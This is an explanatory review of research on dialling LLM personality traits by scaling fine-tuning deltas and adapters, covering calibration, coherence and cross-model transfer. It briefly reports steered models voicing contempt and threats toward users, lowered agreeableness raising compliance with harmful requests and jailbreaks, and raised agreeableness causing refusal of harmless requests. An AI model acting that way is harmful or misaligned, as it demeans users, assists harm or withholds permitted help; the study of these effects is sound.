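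Deng and colleagues tested their models with realistic dilemmas, such as whether to lend a friend money set aside for a holiday, while Sun and colleagues asked the model about its own character. The teams also used different Llama versions, and Deng and colleagues adjusted γ for each model. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The personality delta covered a wider range on this interview, but that is not good evidence that scaling weights generally gives more control than changing activations.

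For the other baseline, prompting, Sun and colleagues put five randomly chosen adjectives for the trait into the prompt and varied their strength with "a bit", no modifier, or "very". That gives only three levels, so a coefficient allows finer settings. But prompting was more accurate in a separate experiment that set all five traits at once, where the prompts had an average correlation of 0.83 with the questionnaire scores and plain addition of the five deltas had 0.58. The case for the coefficient is strongest for adjusting a single trait.

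### Word counts and what the models wrote

Sun and colleagues used word counts from the models' self-introductions as a second measure. They report patterns similar to those in the interviews, but give no correlation for this measure in the single-trait experiment.

The word-count scores are less independent evidence than they might seem, because the scores for extraversion and neuroticism share two of their five word categories, tentative words and words of certainty. Both categories count positively in each score, so a model that starts to hedge more scores higher on both traits. The word-count scores are also noisy. In the experiment with all five traits, the prompts that correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.83 correlated with the word-count scores at only 0.29.

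Rescaling each category between its lowest and highest observed counts avoids a fixed ceiling like the questionnaire's, which is useful above α = 1. But one unusual text can set an end of the scale, and the rescaled score doesn't show how much the wording changed. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 could mean a few extra words or a completely different way of writing.

Overshoot is easier to see in the texts themselves. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was "only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal". At α = 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" and said it would "discard you like the trash you are". The first statement is selfish, and the second adds contempt and a threat. The tone differs substantially, although the questionnaire scores at the two coefficients can differ by at most about a quarter of a point.

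The example suggests that behaviour continues to change after the score has nearly reached its limit. However, it is only one pair of excerpts, which Sun and colleagues presumably chose because they illustrate the point well. A stronger test would have judges compare many pairs of texts, one from α = 1 and one from α = 2, and choose the less agreeable text in each pair. These comparisons have no lowest score, so they could reveal differences that a five-point scale misses.

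At least in this example, the trait was more extreme at α = 2, but the text was still grammatical and easy to follow.

### Stable AlpacaEval scores and coherence

Sun and colleagues checked whether scaling damaged the models by running AlpacaEval, in which a judge model assesses answers to ordinary requests. They found no notable difference for single deltas between α = 0.1 and α = 2.0. A model stuck in repetition loops would answer such requests badly, so a general collapse before α = 2 is unlikely.

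AlpacaEval measures instruction following, but a model can follow instructions well and still be incoherent in character. It might answer a request for a recipe correctly, then contradict itself in an interview about its habits or start giving insults instead of answers. Coherence in character therefore needs a separate test, using the same texts that are scored for the trait.

The reported scores are also means at each coefficient. If they average over all ten deltas, a serious problem with one of them could easily go unnoticed. For example, if one delta's score fell by half and the other nine stayed the same, the mean would fall by only 5%.

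Another reason for caution is that the trait may hardly appear in these answers. Sun and colleagues compared the internal states of the starting model and the fine-tuned models, and found no significant difference on school mathematics problems but a divergence on personality questions. They take this as a sign that the delta leaves general reasoning alone, but it could equally mean that much of the delta's effect depends on the subject of the conversation. In that case, a stable score on ordinary requests would be weak evidence about texts in which the trait is strong.

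Deng and colleagues used a better design for this purpose. They had ChatGPT rate each answer from 1 to 5 for both the trait and fluency. When they raised or lowered agreeableness, a higher γ strengthened the intended trait but made the text less fluent. They chose γ = 1.4, which gave the strongest trait among the settings that were at least as fluent as prompting. This result concerns activations and may not hold for weights, but the same two ratings would have measured how much coherence fell with each increase in α.

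A single delta might start to cause damage not far above α = 2, where the sweep ends. When Sun and colleagues added five deltas together, AlpacaEval scores fell once the coefficients summed to more than 2.0. The ten deltas partly point in the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.3 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Five deltas at 0.5 each therefore push the model along their common direction about as far as one delta at 2.5. The estimate for a single delta assumes that this common push caused the decline. If conflicts between the five traits caused it, a single delta could be scaled further without damage.

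### The part that all ten deltas share

The similarity between the deltas is surprising for the high and low ends of the same trait. If those two deltas contained only the trait, they would point in roughly opposite directions and their cosine similarity would be negative. Suppose instead that each delta is the sum of a common part c and a trait part t, with the sign of t reversed at the low end:

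δ_high = c + t  and  δ_low = c − t

If c and t are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two deltas is (‖c‖² − ‖t‖²)/(‖c‖² + ‖t‖²). At a similarity of 0.3, the common part c is about 1.4 times as long as the trait part t. This is simplified, since real opposites need not mirror each other exactly, but it shows that more than half of what α multiplies could be unrelated to the trait.

The common part probably includes the style of the dialogues. The high and low subsets use the same social scenes and opening lines, and all of the replies sound like a person with feelings and opinions. A starting model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is already trained to present itself as an AI assistant, so all ten training runs train it to stop doing so.

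The results for negative coefficients fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues subtracted each delta from the starting model (α = −1) to see whether the opposite trait would appear.

| Trait | Starting model | After subtracting the high delta | After subtracting the low delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
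| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

In the paper's table, subtracting a delta lowered the score below the starting model's in all ten cases, which contradicts the text's claim that subtracting a low-trait delta raised it. Still, for every trait, subtracting the low-trait delta left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait one, by 0.45 to 1.40 points. So subtraction does seem to reverse the trait part of the delta, but something else lowers both scores.

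Sun and colleagues noticed that models with subtracted deltas gave answers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the prompt told them to imagine being a real person. They conclude that subtraction also removes some of the model's general ability to hold a natural conversation. A judge rating such an answer for openness or neuroticism may well give it a low score, which would explain why subtracting the low-neuroticism delta lowered even neuroticism.

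The coefficient is therefore a poor way to reverse a trait with this data. Adding the low-extraversion delta is a better way to make a model less extraverted than subtracting the high-extraversion delta, although subtracting gives a lower questionnaire score (1.35 compared with 1.95). Some of that lower score may come from disclaimers rather than introversion. The same common part also grows when α is above 1, so a model at α = 2 has moved twice as far from its assistant style as the fine-tuned model.

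### The same coefficients on other models

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Sun and colleagues report patterns similar to those for Llama, again in plots. This makes it less likely that the response is peculiar to one model, but both models are small, and the same team trained them on the same dialogues. *Fusian* (2026), however, reports that the method failed to give a monotonic response on Qwen3-14B.

A second experiment tested whether a delta keeps its effect when the target model changes. Sun and colleagues combined a Korean version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each personality delta:

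θ = θ_start + 0.6 δ_Korean + 1.4 δ_trait

The researchers also used DaRE, which deletes randomly chosen entries of a delta and enlarges the rest to compensate. Nine of the ten deltas moved the score in the intended direction, but the sizes of the changes differed from those on the original model. Low agreeableness lowered the score by 1.33 points at a coefficient of 1.4, less than half the drop it produced at α = 1 on the original model. The exception was high conscientiousness, where the score fell from 4.00 to 3.38, although it had risen by 1.24 points on the original model.

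These changes don't isolate the effect of the personality delta, because the comparison is with the complete Korean model, while the combined model contains only 0.6 of the Korean weight change. The questionnaire was also in Korean. Still, the result shows that a coefficient that gives a known trait score on one model may not give a similar score on a closely related one, even with the same delta.

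## Hitting a numerical target on Qwen3-14B

Making a model 70% extraverted requires knowing which coefficient produces that score. In *Fusian*, Zehao Chen and Rong Pan set target intensities and measured how far the model's scores were from them. Scaling a personality delta missed the target by an average of 11.4 points out of 100, while their own method, which mixes adapters saved at different points in training, missed by 6.8. The experiment also independently retests coefficient scaling, using a larger model and different training data than Sun and colleagues did.

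### Scores from a Myers-Briggs questionnaire

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator describes personality with four pairs of opposites: extraversion and introversion, sensing and intuition (attention to concrete facts or to patterns and possibilities), thinking and feeling (deciding by logic or by sympathy), and judging and perceiving (being organised or spontaneous). It normally sorts people into sixteen types, but Chen and Pan treat the position between two opposites as a percentage.

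Their questionnaire and training data come from *Extroversion or Introversion?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The questionnaire has 200 items from public tests, 50 for each pair of traits. One item asks how people who know you describe you, and offers "Logical and clarity" as option A and "Passionate and sensitive" as option B. The model answers with a number from 1 (strongly A) to 5 (strongly B). For the training data, Chen and Wu's team had GPT-3.5 write questions and answer them in character, producing 2,500 examples for each of the eight traits. As with the Big Five dialogues, none were written to show a moderate trait.

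To score the answers, Chen and Pan give an option 2 points for strong agreement and 1 point for agreement. A neutral answer gives no points to either side. The score is then

P = 100 × S_target / (S_target + S_opposite)

where S_target and S_opposite are the points for the two ends of the pair. Neutral answers drop out entirely, so quite different models can get the same score. A model that strongly prefers the extraverted option on 35 items and the introverted one on 15 scores 70%. Another that mildly prefers the extraverted option on seven items and the introverted one on three, and is neutral on the other forty, also scores 70%. At the top of the scale, mild agreement with all fifty extraverted options already gives 100%, and strong agreement can't add anything to it. The percentage therefore measures how consistently the model leans one way more than how far it leans.

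### Results for eight traits

The mean absolute error is the average distance between target and score, whether the score is too high or too low. The correlation measures how closely the relationship between scores and targets fits a straight line. A model that always scores 20 points above its target has a perfect correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 20.

The table compares three methods that change the weights: scaling a delta, picking the training checkpoint whose score is nearest to the target, and using the learned mixture of checkpoints. Each cell gives the mean error, then the correlation.

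| Trait | Scaled delta | Nearest checkpoint | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 13.50; 0.53 | 9.58; 0.64 | 8.26; 0.75 |
| Introversion | 11.80; 0.70 | 8.60; 0.76 | 6.75; 0.85 |
| Intuition | 16.93; −0.15 | 13.81; 0.54 | 11.88; 0.79 |
| Sensing | 10.53; 0.68 | 5.00; 0.94 | 4.49; 0.96 |
| Feeling | 11.21; 0.84 | 12.87; 0.49 | 4.95; 0.97 |
| Thinking | 7.51; 0.84 | 12.80; 0.75 | 5.44; 0.93 |
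| Perceiving | 8.16; 0.79 | 8.54; 0.71 | 6.35; 0.89 |
| Judging | 11.27; 0.75 | 10.26; 0.70 | 6.21; 0.90 |
| All eight | 11.36; 0.62 | 10.18; 0.69 | 6.79; 0.88 |

Scaling did worse than the nearest checkpoint overall, but it had lower error for feeling, thinking and perceiving. Intuition alone accounts for much of scaling's low average correlation, which would be 0.73 with intuition excluded.

Asking for a percentage in the prompt worked less well than any of these. GPT-5-mini missed the target by 14.97 points with a correlation of 0.35, and Qwen3-14B missed by 24.46 with a correlation of 0.17. PISF, which fine-tunes a model on a trait and then also prompts for that trait, missed by 19.08 with a correlation of about zero. Chen and colleagues designed PISF to make a personality strong and hard to dislodge, so its poor control over intermediate levels is unsurprising.

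These figures don't show how good an error of 11.36 is, because the range of targets is unclear. Chen and Pan describe the correlation test as using evenly spaced targets, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on to 100. But the intuition delta's error and correlation can't both come from the same answers to those eleven targets. Let d be the target minus 50. If a model hit every target, the products of d and the score would add up to 11,000, and each point of error can lower that sum by at most 50. The intuition delta's mean error of 16.93 makes about 186 points over eleven targets, so the sum would still be at least about 1,690. A positive sum means a positive correlation, but the table gives −0.15.

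The errors were probably measured on other targets, perhaps only those within each trait's reach. A model that always scores 50 would miss the eleven targets from 0 to 100 by an average of 27 points. If the targets ran only from 50 to 100, a model that always scored 75 would miss by an average of 15, so an error of 11.36 would be a modest improvement over ignoring the target. The methods can still be ranked by their errors if they were all tested on the same targets.

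### What the retest says about scaling

The correlation of 0.62 and Sun and colleagues' figure of above 0.9 measure different things, so they don't conflict. Sun and colleagues correlated the score with α, while the retest correlated it with the target, so the retest result also depends on how α was chosen for each target. *Fusian* describes the coefficients as manual and gives neither their values nor a rule for choosing them. If they were chosen by assuming a linear response, a delta with a smooth but curved response would do badly in this test.

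A trait can also have a low positive correlation without ever going down as α goes up. For example, a score that stays flat over the first ten of eleven targets and jumps at the last one never falls, but its correlation with the target is only 0.50. Scaling gave a negative correlation only for Intuition, so a higher target must sometimes have produced a lower score for that trait.

Chen and Pan suggest that intuition is harder to control because it shows up in language more subtly than thinking or feeling does. But sensing is measured with the same fifty questions, and for sensing, scaling reached 0.68 and the nearest checkpoint reached 0.94. So the problem seems to be the intuition delta rather than the pair as a whole. The starting model may already lean strongly towards intuition, as Llama did towards openness, a fairly similar trait. The delta would then have little room to raise the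 score, and chance variation between runs could produce a small negative correlation.

### Training checkpoints as another dial

For the nearest-checkpoint method, Chen and Pan fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on one trait, saved it after every training step, and gave the model the questionnaire each time. To reach a target of 70%, the method uses the saved adapter that scored closest to it, so no coefficient is needed.

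The trait rose unevenly. In the run for feeling, the adapter from step 3 scored 61.22% and the one from step 6 scored 51.06%. The score then rose by about 1.4 points per step to about 96% at step 38, and by about 0.05 points per step after that, reaching 100% at step 119.

Chen and Pan interpret the slow finish as diminishing returns near the extreme, but there are two other likely causes. The scale ends at 100, so the last few points depend on the few questions that the model still answers the other way. The learning rate also followed a cosine schedule, so each training step moved the weights less as the run went on. The score may therefore flatten much less over α than over training steps.

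The saved adapters also lie on the curved path that training took, so the one from step 38 is not just a scaled-down version of the final adapter. Researchers sometimes treat checkpoints and scaled models as roughly equivalent. *WARP* (2026), a method for working out what data a model was fine-tuned on, needs intermediate checkpoints, which developers rarely release. It instead uses points on the straight line between the starting and fine-tuned models, which it calls pseudo-checkpoints. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) scales weight changes down to test whether training went further than necessary, since a model may gain most of its new skill early and then go on losing general ability. Both uses assume that models on the straight line are much like those on the real path. For a personality trait, the scores in the table give a reason to doubt this, because scaling did much better than choosing a checkpoint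 on thinking and much worse on sensing, which would be odd if the two methods were interchangeable.

### Mixing ten checkpoints

The learned mixture starts from the same saved adapters. Chen and Pan first remove the unstable ones by discarding groups of three consecutive checkpoints whose scores have a variance above 10 (a standard deviation of about 3 points). From the rest, they pick ten adapters whose scores are spread as evenly as possible between the lowest and the highest.

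A small neural network, the policy network, then learns how to combine the ten. It receives the target percentage and produces ten positive numbers. These define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of weights that are positive and add up to 1. The system draws one such set, w₁ to w₁₀, and builds the mixed adapter

δ_mix = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₁₀δ₁₀

The model answers questionnaire items with this adapter loaded, and the policy network earns a reward that depends on the miss:

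R = exp(−20 × miss) + 0.5 if the miss is below 0.01

Here the miss is a fraction, so 0.01 means one percentage point. The reward is 0.14 for a miss of 10 points, 0.37 for 5 points, and 1.40 for half a point. Training increases the probability of weight sets whose reward was above the recent average. It runs for 20 rounds of 32 targets, or 640 requests in all.

The weights add up to 1, so the mixture always lies between the saved adapters and can't extrapolate beyond them. It still offers more choices than a single coefficient because ten weights can vary at once.

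Chen and Pan tested which parts of the method matter, apparently using the feeling trait, since the full method's scores match those reported for it. Replacing the policy network with a simple rule that blends the two adapters on either side of the target raised the error from 4.95 to 10.02 and lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.53. Keeping the unstable checkpoints raised the error to 9.21, and using a simpler reward that falls linearly with distance from the target raised it to 7.08.

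The plain blending rule often missed the target, even though the two adapters it blended had known scores on either side of it. If the score changes that unevenly between two nearby points on a training path, someone scaling weights probably can't predict the score at α = 0.5 from the scores at α = 0 and α = 1.

They also show the mixture's replies to a user who had failed at a presentation. At 20% feeling, the model analysed what went wrong and called failure "just data for improvement". At 80%, it offered sympathy and "a big hug". The question was not from the questionnaire, so the difference carried over to at least one ordinary request.

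### Reasons for caution about the comparison

The learned mixture had a final error of 4.95, against 10.02 for the plain blending rule, but some of that gap may come from fitting to the test. The same fifty questions per pair were used to score the checkpoints, reward the policy network and measure the final error. With 640 requests to learn from, the network could find weights that suit those particular questions, while the blending rule had no such training. Training on 25 of the questions and testing on the other 25 would have been fairer. Even then, a good result would only cover questionnaire answers, which may not match how the model behaves elsewhere.

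Chen and Pan also ran the rival method themselves. Researchers usually know their own method better and tune it more carefully, and here the scaled delta depended on coefficients that the paper doesn't explain. All of the weight-changing methods were tested on only one model, Qwen3-14B, and the results have no error bars. The 1.2-point difference between scaling and the nearest checkpoint is too small to rank the two confidently. The mixture's advantage is larger and appears for all eight traits, so it would probably also appear in a fairer test, though it might be smaller.

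### Choosing a coefficient from a measured curve

A scaled delta can be given the same help as the mixture without a policy network. The method is to measure the response curve at a few coefficients and read it backwards, from the wanted score to α. In this invented example, a judge scores extraversion from 0 to 100 on a set of calibration prompts:

| α | Measured score | Fitted curve, all six points | Fitted curve, without α = 2.5 |
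|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 69.3 | 72 |
| 2.0 | 76 | 69.3 | 76 |
| 2.5 | 60 | 69.3 | – |

The fit is an isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never decreases. It leaves rising scores unchanged and replaces each falling stretch with its average. The curve rises from 42 at α = 0.5 to 58 at α = 1.0, so linear interpolation gives α = 0.75 for a target of 50. The last step is to run the model at α = 0.75 on prompts not used in the fit. If it scores 46 on them, the error is 4 points. Adjusting α until these prompts also score 50 would make them calibration prompts, and measuring the error would then require a third set.

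The score drops at α = 2.5, perhaps because the text is breaking down and the judge no longer recognises the trait. As a result, a score of 65 corresponds to two coefficients, about 1.25 where the curve rises and 2.34 where it falls, and only the smaller one gives good text. The isotonic fit averages the last three points to 69.3, which makes a target of 72 appear unreachable even though α = 1.5 scored exactly 72. Removing the last point solves this, so it makes sense to measure coherence on the same texts and end the curve where coherence starts to fall.

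A reversal causes larger errors when the measurements are too sparse to reveal it. Suppose someone had tested only α = 0, 1.0 and 2.5. The scores of 30, 58 and 60 look like a curve that rises and levels off. For a target of 59, the fit gives α = 1.75, where the model scores about 74.

Where the trait score is nearly flat, a small measuring error can shift the chosen coefficient a lot. From α = 1.5 to 2.0 the score rises by only 4 points, so an error of 3 points shifts the coefficient by almost 0.4. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the same error shifts it by less than 0.1. The larger shift barely changes the trait score, but it does affect everything else that varies with α, such as coherence or the harshness of the wording.

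### Calibration in practice

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, carried out this procedure on three models. They trained a controller that changes the model's internal activity as it writes, with a strength setting T, rather than scaling weights. Their results therefore show how well the calibration works, but not how a personality delta responds to scaling. They measured seven traits, including humour, rudeness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), at thirteen values of T from 0 to 3. They fitted an isotonic curve on ten questions, then tested targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on ten others. Where the curve was flat, they used the smallest T in the flat section.

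The average errors were 6.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2 for Qwen3-8B and 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B. These averages exclude targets outside the fitted curve, which were 6 of 28 for Llama, 8 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, so Gemma's low error covers only half of its targets. Many of the excluded targets were too low to reach, because the model already showed more of the trait than the target and the controller can only add to it. A single personality delta with positive coefficients has the same limitation.

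The results for rudeness on Llama show both a steep and a flat stretch of a real curve:

| Target | Strength T | Score on new questions | Error | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 87.3 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 48.4 | 8.4 | 84.4 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 79.8 |
| 80 | 2.78 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 70.5 |

The errors are largest at the first two targets, where the curve is so steep that a change of 0.18 in T moved the score by 39 points instead of the intended 20. Going from 60 to 80 took ten times as much extra strength. The scores landed close to both of those targets, but coherence fell by 9 points.

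Some curves do reverse. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), whose method also changes internal activity, two of five traits rose with the coefficient until the output suddenly collapsed. For a third, the model's eagerness to use tools, medium coefficients made performance worse and high ones produced a new, stable kind of behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such reversals mathematically and reports supporting tests on eleven language models. An isotonic fit would hide all of these shapes, so one should look at the raw scores before trusting it.

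Calibration also controls only the average score. When Jin and colleagues requested a sycophancy of 40 from Llama, the answer they show scored 83, although the average over all the test questions at that setting was 38.

In their closest comparison to the *Fusian* retest, they tested their controller against a fixed direction multiplied by a coefficient, calibrating both the same way on Qwen3-8B. The fixed direction missed by an average of 8.2 points on the nine of twelve targets it could reach, and the controller missed by an average of 6.2 on the eleven it could reach. Because the two averages cover different targets, they don't prove that the controller is more accurate, but they suggest that a simple multiplier can come fairly close to a requested score once someone has measured how the score changes with the coefficient.

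The measurement has to be repeated whenever the delta or the model changes. The calibrated strength for a sycophancy of 40 was 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the strength for a sycophancy of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. Their smallest calibration used 390 answers per trait, with three answers to each of ten questions at each of thirteen strengths.

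## Big Five adapters scaled across six models

Jin and colleagues found that a calibrated strength doesn't carry over from one model to another, but they adjusted internal activity, not weights. The evidence so far on weight changes covers three models, two from Sun and colleagues and one from Chen and Pan. In July 2026, Luke Baines and colleagues at LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested more models in *Persona Cartography*. They trained amplifiers and suppressors for the Big Five traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They conclude that trait expression changes largely monotonically with α in all six. They also trained an adapter meant to change no trait, but it still changed the model's behaviour.

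### Training on opposite answers

The adapters come from a modified version of Open Character Training, which has two stages. The first is preference training with DPO. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers questions in the character described by a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements about the trait. The constitution for high extraversion states that the model is like a person high in extraversion, is unlike a person low in it, and does not vary on the other four traits. Each full constitution has twelve statements, two for each of six facets of the trait, according to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* (2026), a page from an unreviewed project that retrained the ten adapters on another model.

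The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on text in which the model reflects on its own character and talks with itself. Together, the two stages teach the model to behave in line with the trait and to describe itself as having it.

Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected answer in each DPO pair, and report that this gave a cleaner direction and made the traits less entangled. If the model in training wrote the rejected answers instead, the two answers would differ in the trait and also in everything else that separates GLM from Llama, such as vocabulary and length. An amplifier and a suppressor trained on those pairs would probably both learn to sound more like GLM.

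The weights reflect this choice. On Llama, each trait's amplifier and suppressor have a negative cosine similarity, whereas Sun and colleagues' high and low deltas had a similarity above 0.3. A negative similarity means the trait part t is longer than the common part c. When Baines and colleagues trained without teacher-written pairs, the main directions of variation among the adapters no longer placed amplifiers and suppressors on opposite sides of the starting model.

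The result depends little on the teacher, since using DeepSeek-V3.2 instead produced adapters that behaved essentially the same. It also depends little on adapter size. The team trained at rank 64 and then reduced the rank, and the trait effect remained strong even at rank 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank 1 keeps only 8,192 of the adapter's 524,288 numbers, so the part of the weight change that carries the trait may be very simple.

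### Which models took which tests

Only Llama went through the full set of tests.

| Test | What it measures | Models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIT | How the model describes itself, by multiple choice | All six |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects, by multiple choice | All six |
| GSM8K and TruthfulQA | School mathematics; resistance to common misconceptions | Llama only |
| Judge's trait and coherence scores | Text that the model writes | Llama only |
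| Frustration over eight turns | Replies to problems with no solution | Gemma-3-27B-IT only |

On Llama, all ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction, both on TRAIT and in the judge's scores, and each moved its own trait more than any other. Scores on the capability tests fell little, and often not at all. For the other five models, the evidence that expression follows α comes from TRAIT. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because the second training stage directly teaches the model to describe itself as high or low in the trait. Still, the agreement across three model families makes it unlikely that a monotonic response is specific to Llama.

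"Largely" allows for exceptions, and an exception on TRAIT can result from how the test is scored. The scoring program reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If an adapter also makes the model wordy, the model may start a sentence instead of naming a letter, and the measured trait can drop even though the model's character hasn't changed. Baines and colleagues mention this problem and add that a highly neurotic model might consider neuroticism bad and answer accordingly.

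### Unequal room on the judge's scale

The judge, calibrated against a human-validated panel, scores each trait in Llama's text from −4 to 4. The unmodified Llama scores 2 for openness, above the scale's midpoint of 0, so an amplifier can raise that score by at most 2 points, while a suppressor can lower it by up to 6.

Two equally strong adapters can therefore stop changing the score at very different coefficients, as on Sun and colleagues' five-point scale. If both openness adapters moved the score by 1.5 points per unit of α, the amplifier would reach the top of the scale at α = 1.33 and the suppressor would reach the bottom at α = 4.

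One remedy is to divide each shift by the room available in that direction. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), from the same unreviewed project, does this on a judge scale from 1 to 7:

upward shift = (x − x_start)/(7 − x_start)  and  downward shift = (x − x_start)/(x_start − 1)

where x is the score with the adapter and x_start the score without it. The project's starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores 5.59 for conscientiousness. The amplifier used up 35% of the room above that score and the suppressor 48% of the room below. Those percentages look similar, but the first is a rise of 0.5 points and the second a drop of 2.2. Neither version is wrong. The percentage is better for asking how close an adapter came to the end of the scale, and the raw score is better for asking how different the text became.

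A high starting score doesn't explain every weak amplifier, though. The same project had earlier averaged the scores of ten adapters, each trained on a single adjective such as "neat", and found no rise in conscientiousness. It first attributed this to a lack of room for the score to rise, but the adapter trained on the whole trait then achieved the 35% with the same starting model and questions.

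### Frustration in Gemma

The best evidence of graded control outside a questionnaire comes from Gemma-3-27B-IT. Soligo and colleagues found that this model writes increasingly frustrated and desperate replies when it can't solve a problem. Baines and colleagues recreated that situation in eight-turn conversations about impossible problems. One reply included "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". A model judge scored the frustration in each response, and the team recorded the average score and the share of responses scoring above 5.

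The team ran the test with the neuroticism amplifier and suppressor at several coefficients. The amplifier clearly increased frustration, and the suppressor clearly reduced it. The direction of the effect is expected because frustration is close to the definition of neuroticism, but the training questions covered everyday matters such as missed deadlines at work, which differ from a long argument over an unsolvable puzzle. The suppressor also reduced a behavior that the unmodified model shows, which is more useful than changing its answers to a questionnaire.

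The two measures can give curves of different shapes for the same change in behaviour. Suppose that scores at each coefficient are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the average rises in equal steps from 3 to 4, 5, 6 and 7, the share above 5 goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The average is therefore better for judging whether behaviour changes steadily with α, and the share is better for avoiding desperate replies.

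Negative coefficients worked here too. The neuroticism amplifier at α = −1 had an effect similar to the suppressor's at α = 1, and the suppressor at α = −1 had an effect similar to the amplifier's at α = 1. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, subtracting any delta lowered the trait score, whether it came from the high or low end of the trait. The negative similarity between opposite adapters probably explains the difference, since it means that subtracting an amplifier mostly subtracts the trait.

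The amplifier and suppressor adapters for a trait are still far from exact opposites. In *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, which covers only the first training stage, the lines through the two adapters meet at 65 to 83 degrees. Exact opposites would lie on the same line. Subtracting one adapter and adding the other are therefore different changes to the weights with much the same effect on this behaviour, and they may have different side effects.

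### Other behaviour at a fixed coefficient

Baines and colleagues tested whether the adapter's effect lasts through a conversation by tracking openness in Llama over 15 turns, with 20 conversations per condition. The unmodified model's openness varied a lot. A system prompt asking for less openness worked at first and then lost its effect, while the adapter kept openness low and steady throughout. Activation capping, which limits how far the model's internal activity can move in a chosen direction, also kept openness low and steady, but its text scored slightly lower for coherence. The team did not match the strengths of these methods, so the comparison is fair for drift but can't show which method lowers openness most.

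They also tested how much the adapters depend on the exact model they were trained on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fine-tuned version of a base model, and interpolating between the two produces intermediate models. The adapters still shifted the trait in a model only 25% of the way from base to instruct. The effect weakened closer to the base model, but base models are also bad at answering multiple-choice questionnaires, so the test may have stopped measuring the trait properly while the adapter still worked. Sun and colleagues' mixed results on the Korean Llama are a reason not to generalise from this, since an adapter transfers more easily to a model interpolated from the one it was trained on than to a model that somebody else trained for another language.

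Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests on a test called CoCoNot, even though the team's definition of agreeableness includes compliance. The definition also includes altruism and concern for others, which may matter more when a request is harmful. Raising agreeableness reduced compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

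### Larger models and larger coefficients

Baines and colleagues report that scaling an adapter by a large coefficient lowers MMLU accuracy much less in the larger models than in the smaller ones. They suggest that one might therefore push a trait much further in a large model, but they leave this as an open question.

The simplest possible reason is that α = 2 disturbs a larger model less. The same training recipe could produce a change that is smaller relative to the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model than to those of a 4-billion-parameter one. In that case, the larger model hasn't tolerated more disturbance, and its trait may have shifted less too. Comparing accuracy losses at equal trait shift, such as halfway to the end of the scale, would settle this. If the larger model still loses less accuracy, it may have more weights to spare for the trait change, or it may store its knowledge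 in a way that the adapter disturbs less.

MMLU is also a narrow test of damage. Each question has four options and the model only has to favour the right letter, so it can keep a good score while its longer texts become repetitive. An adapter that makes the model wordy can also lower the score without removing any knowledge. The judge's coherence scores would help, but the team collected them only for Llama.

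For Llama, they estimated a limit by applying five adapters at once, one per trait, with random coefficients. MMLU accuracy held up fairly well until the coefficients summed to about 2, after which a drop became much more likely. Sun and colleagues found the same figure, 2.0, when they added five deltas to the same Llama model. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the two teams used different training methods, tests and units of α.

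The sum is also a poor measure of how far the weights have moved. The ten adapters have roughly equal lengths. If five of them pointed in unrelated directions, each at a coefficient of 0.4, the total change would have a length of

√(5 × 0.4²) = 0.89

in units of one adapter, although the coefficients add up to 2. A single adapter at α = 2 has the same sum and a length of 2. This may be one reason why accuracy fell with the sum only unpredictably in the team's data, along with the fact that some adapters did more harm than others. It also means that the figure of 2 can't simply serve as the limit for one adapter on its own.

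### What breaks in a model of 1920s English

As a robustness check, Baines and colleagues ran their procedure on "talkie", a language model trained only on text from before 1930. Its training data doesn't cover AI and it can't follow multiple-choice formats, so the team rewrote the constitution as the self-description of "a correspondent of the year 1928" and reworded the questions in period English, with a job offer arriving by telegram, for example. They also instructed the model judge not to lower the coherence score for old-fashioned prose, but only for real failures such as repetition loops, garbled characters, ungrammatical or abandoned sentences, and logically unrelated sentences.

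Coherence was worse than in modern models, and some adapters failed to shift their trait. But the conscientiousness suppressor worked, and the team printed its answers to one question about how to resist going back to a place or habit that keeps distracting you.

| α | Answer | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises replacing the distraction with a stronger counter-attraction, such as hunting and fishing in place of gaming | About 150 words |
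| 1 | Advises turning away from it and finding pleasanter company and more interesting thoughts | About 50 words |
| 1.5 | Complains in the first person that distraction is irritating and uncomfortable | About 140 words |
| 2 | "by not going back." | 4 words |

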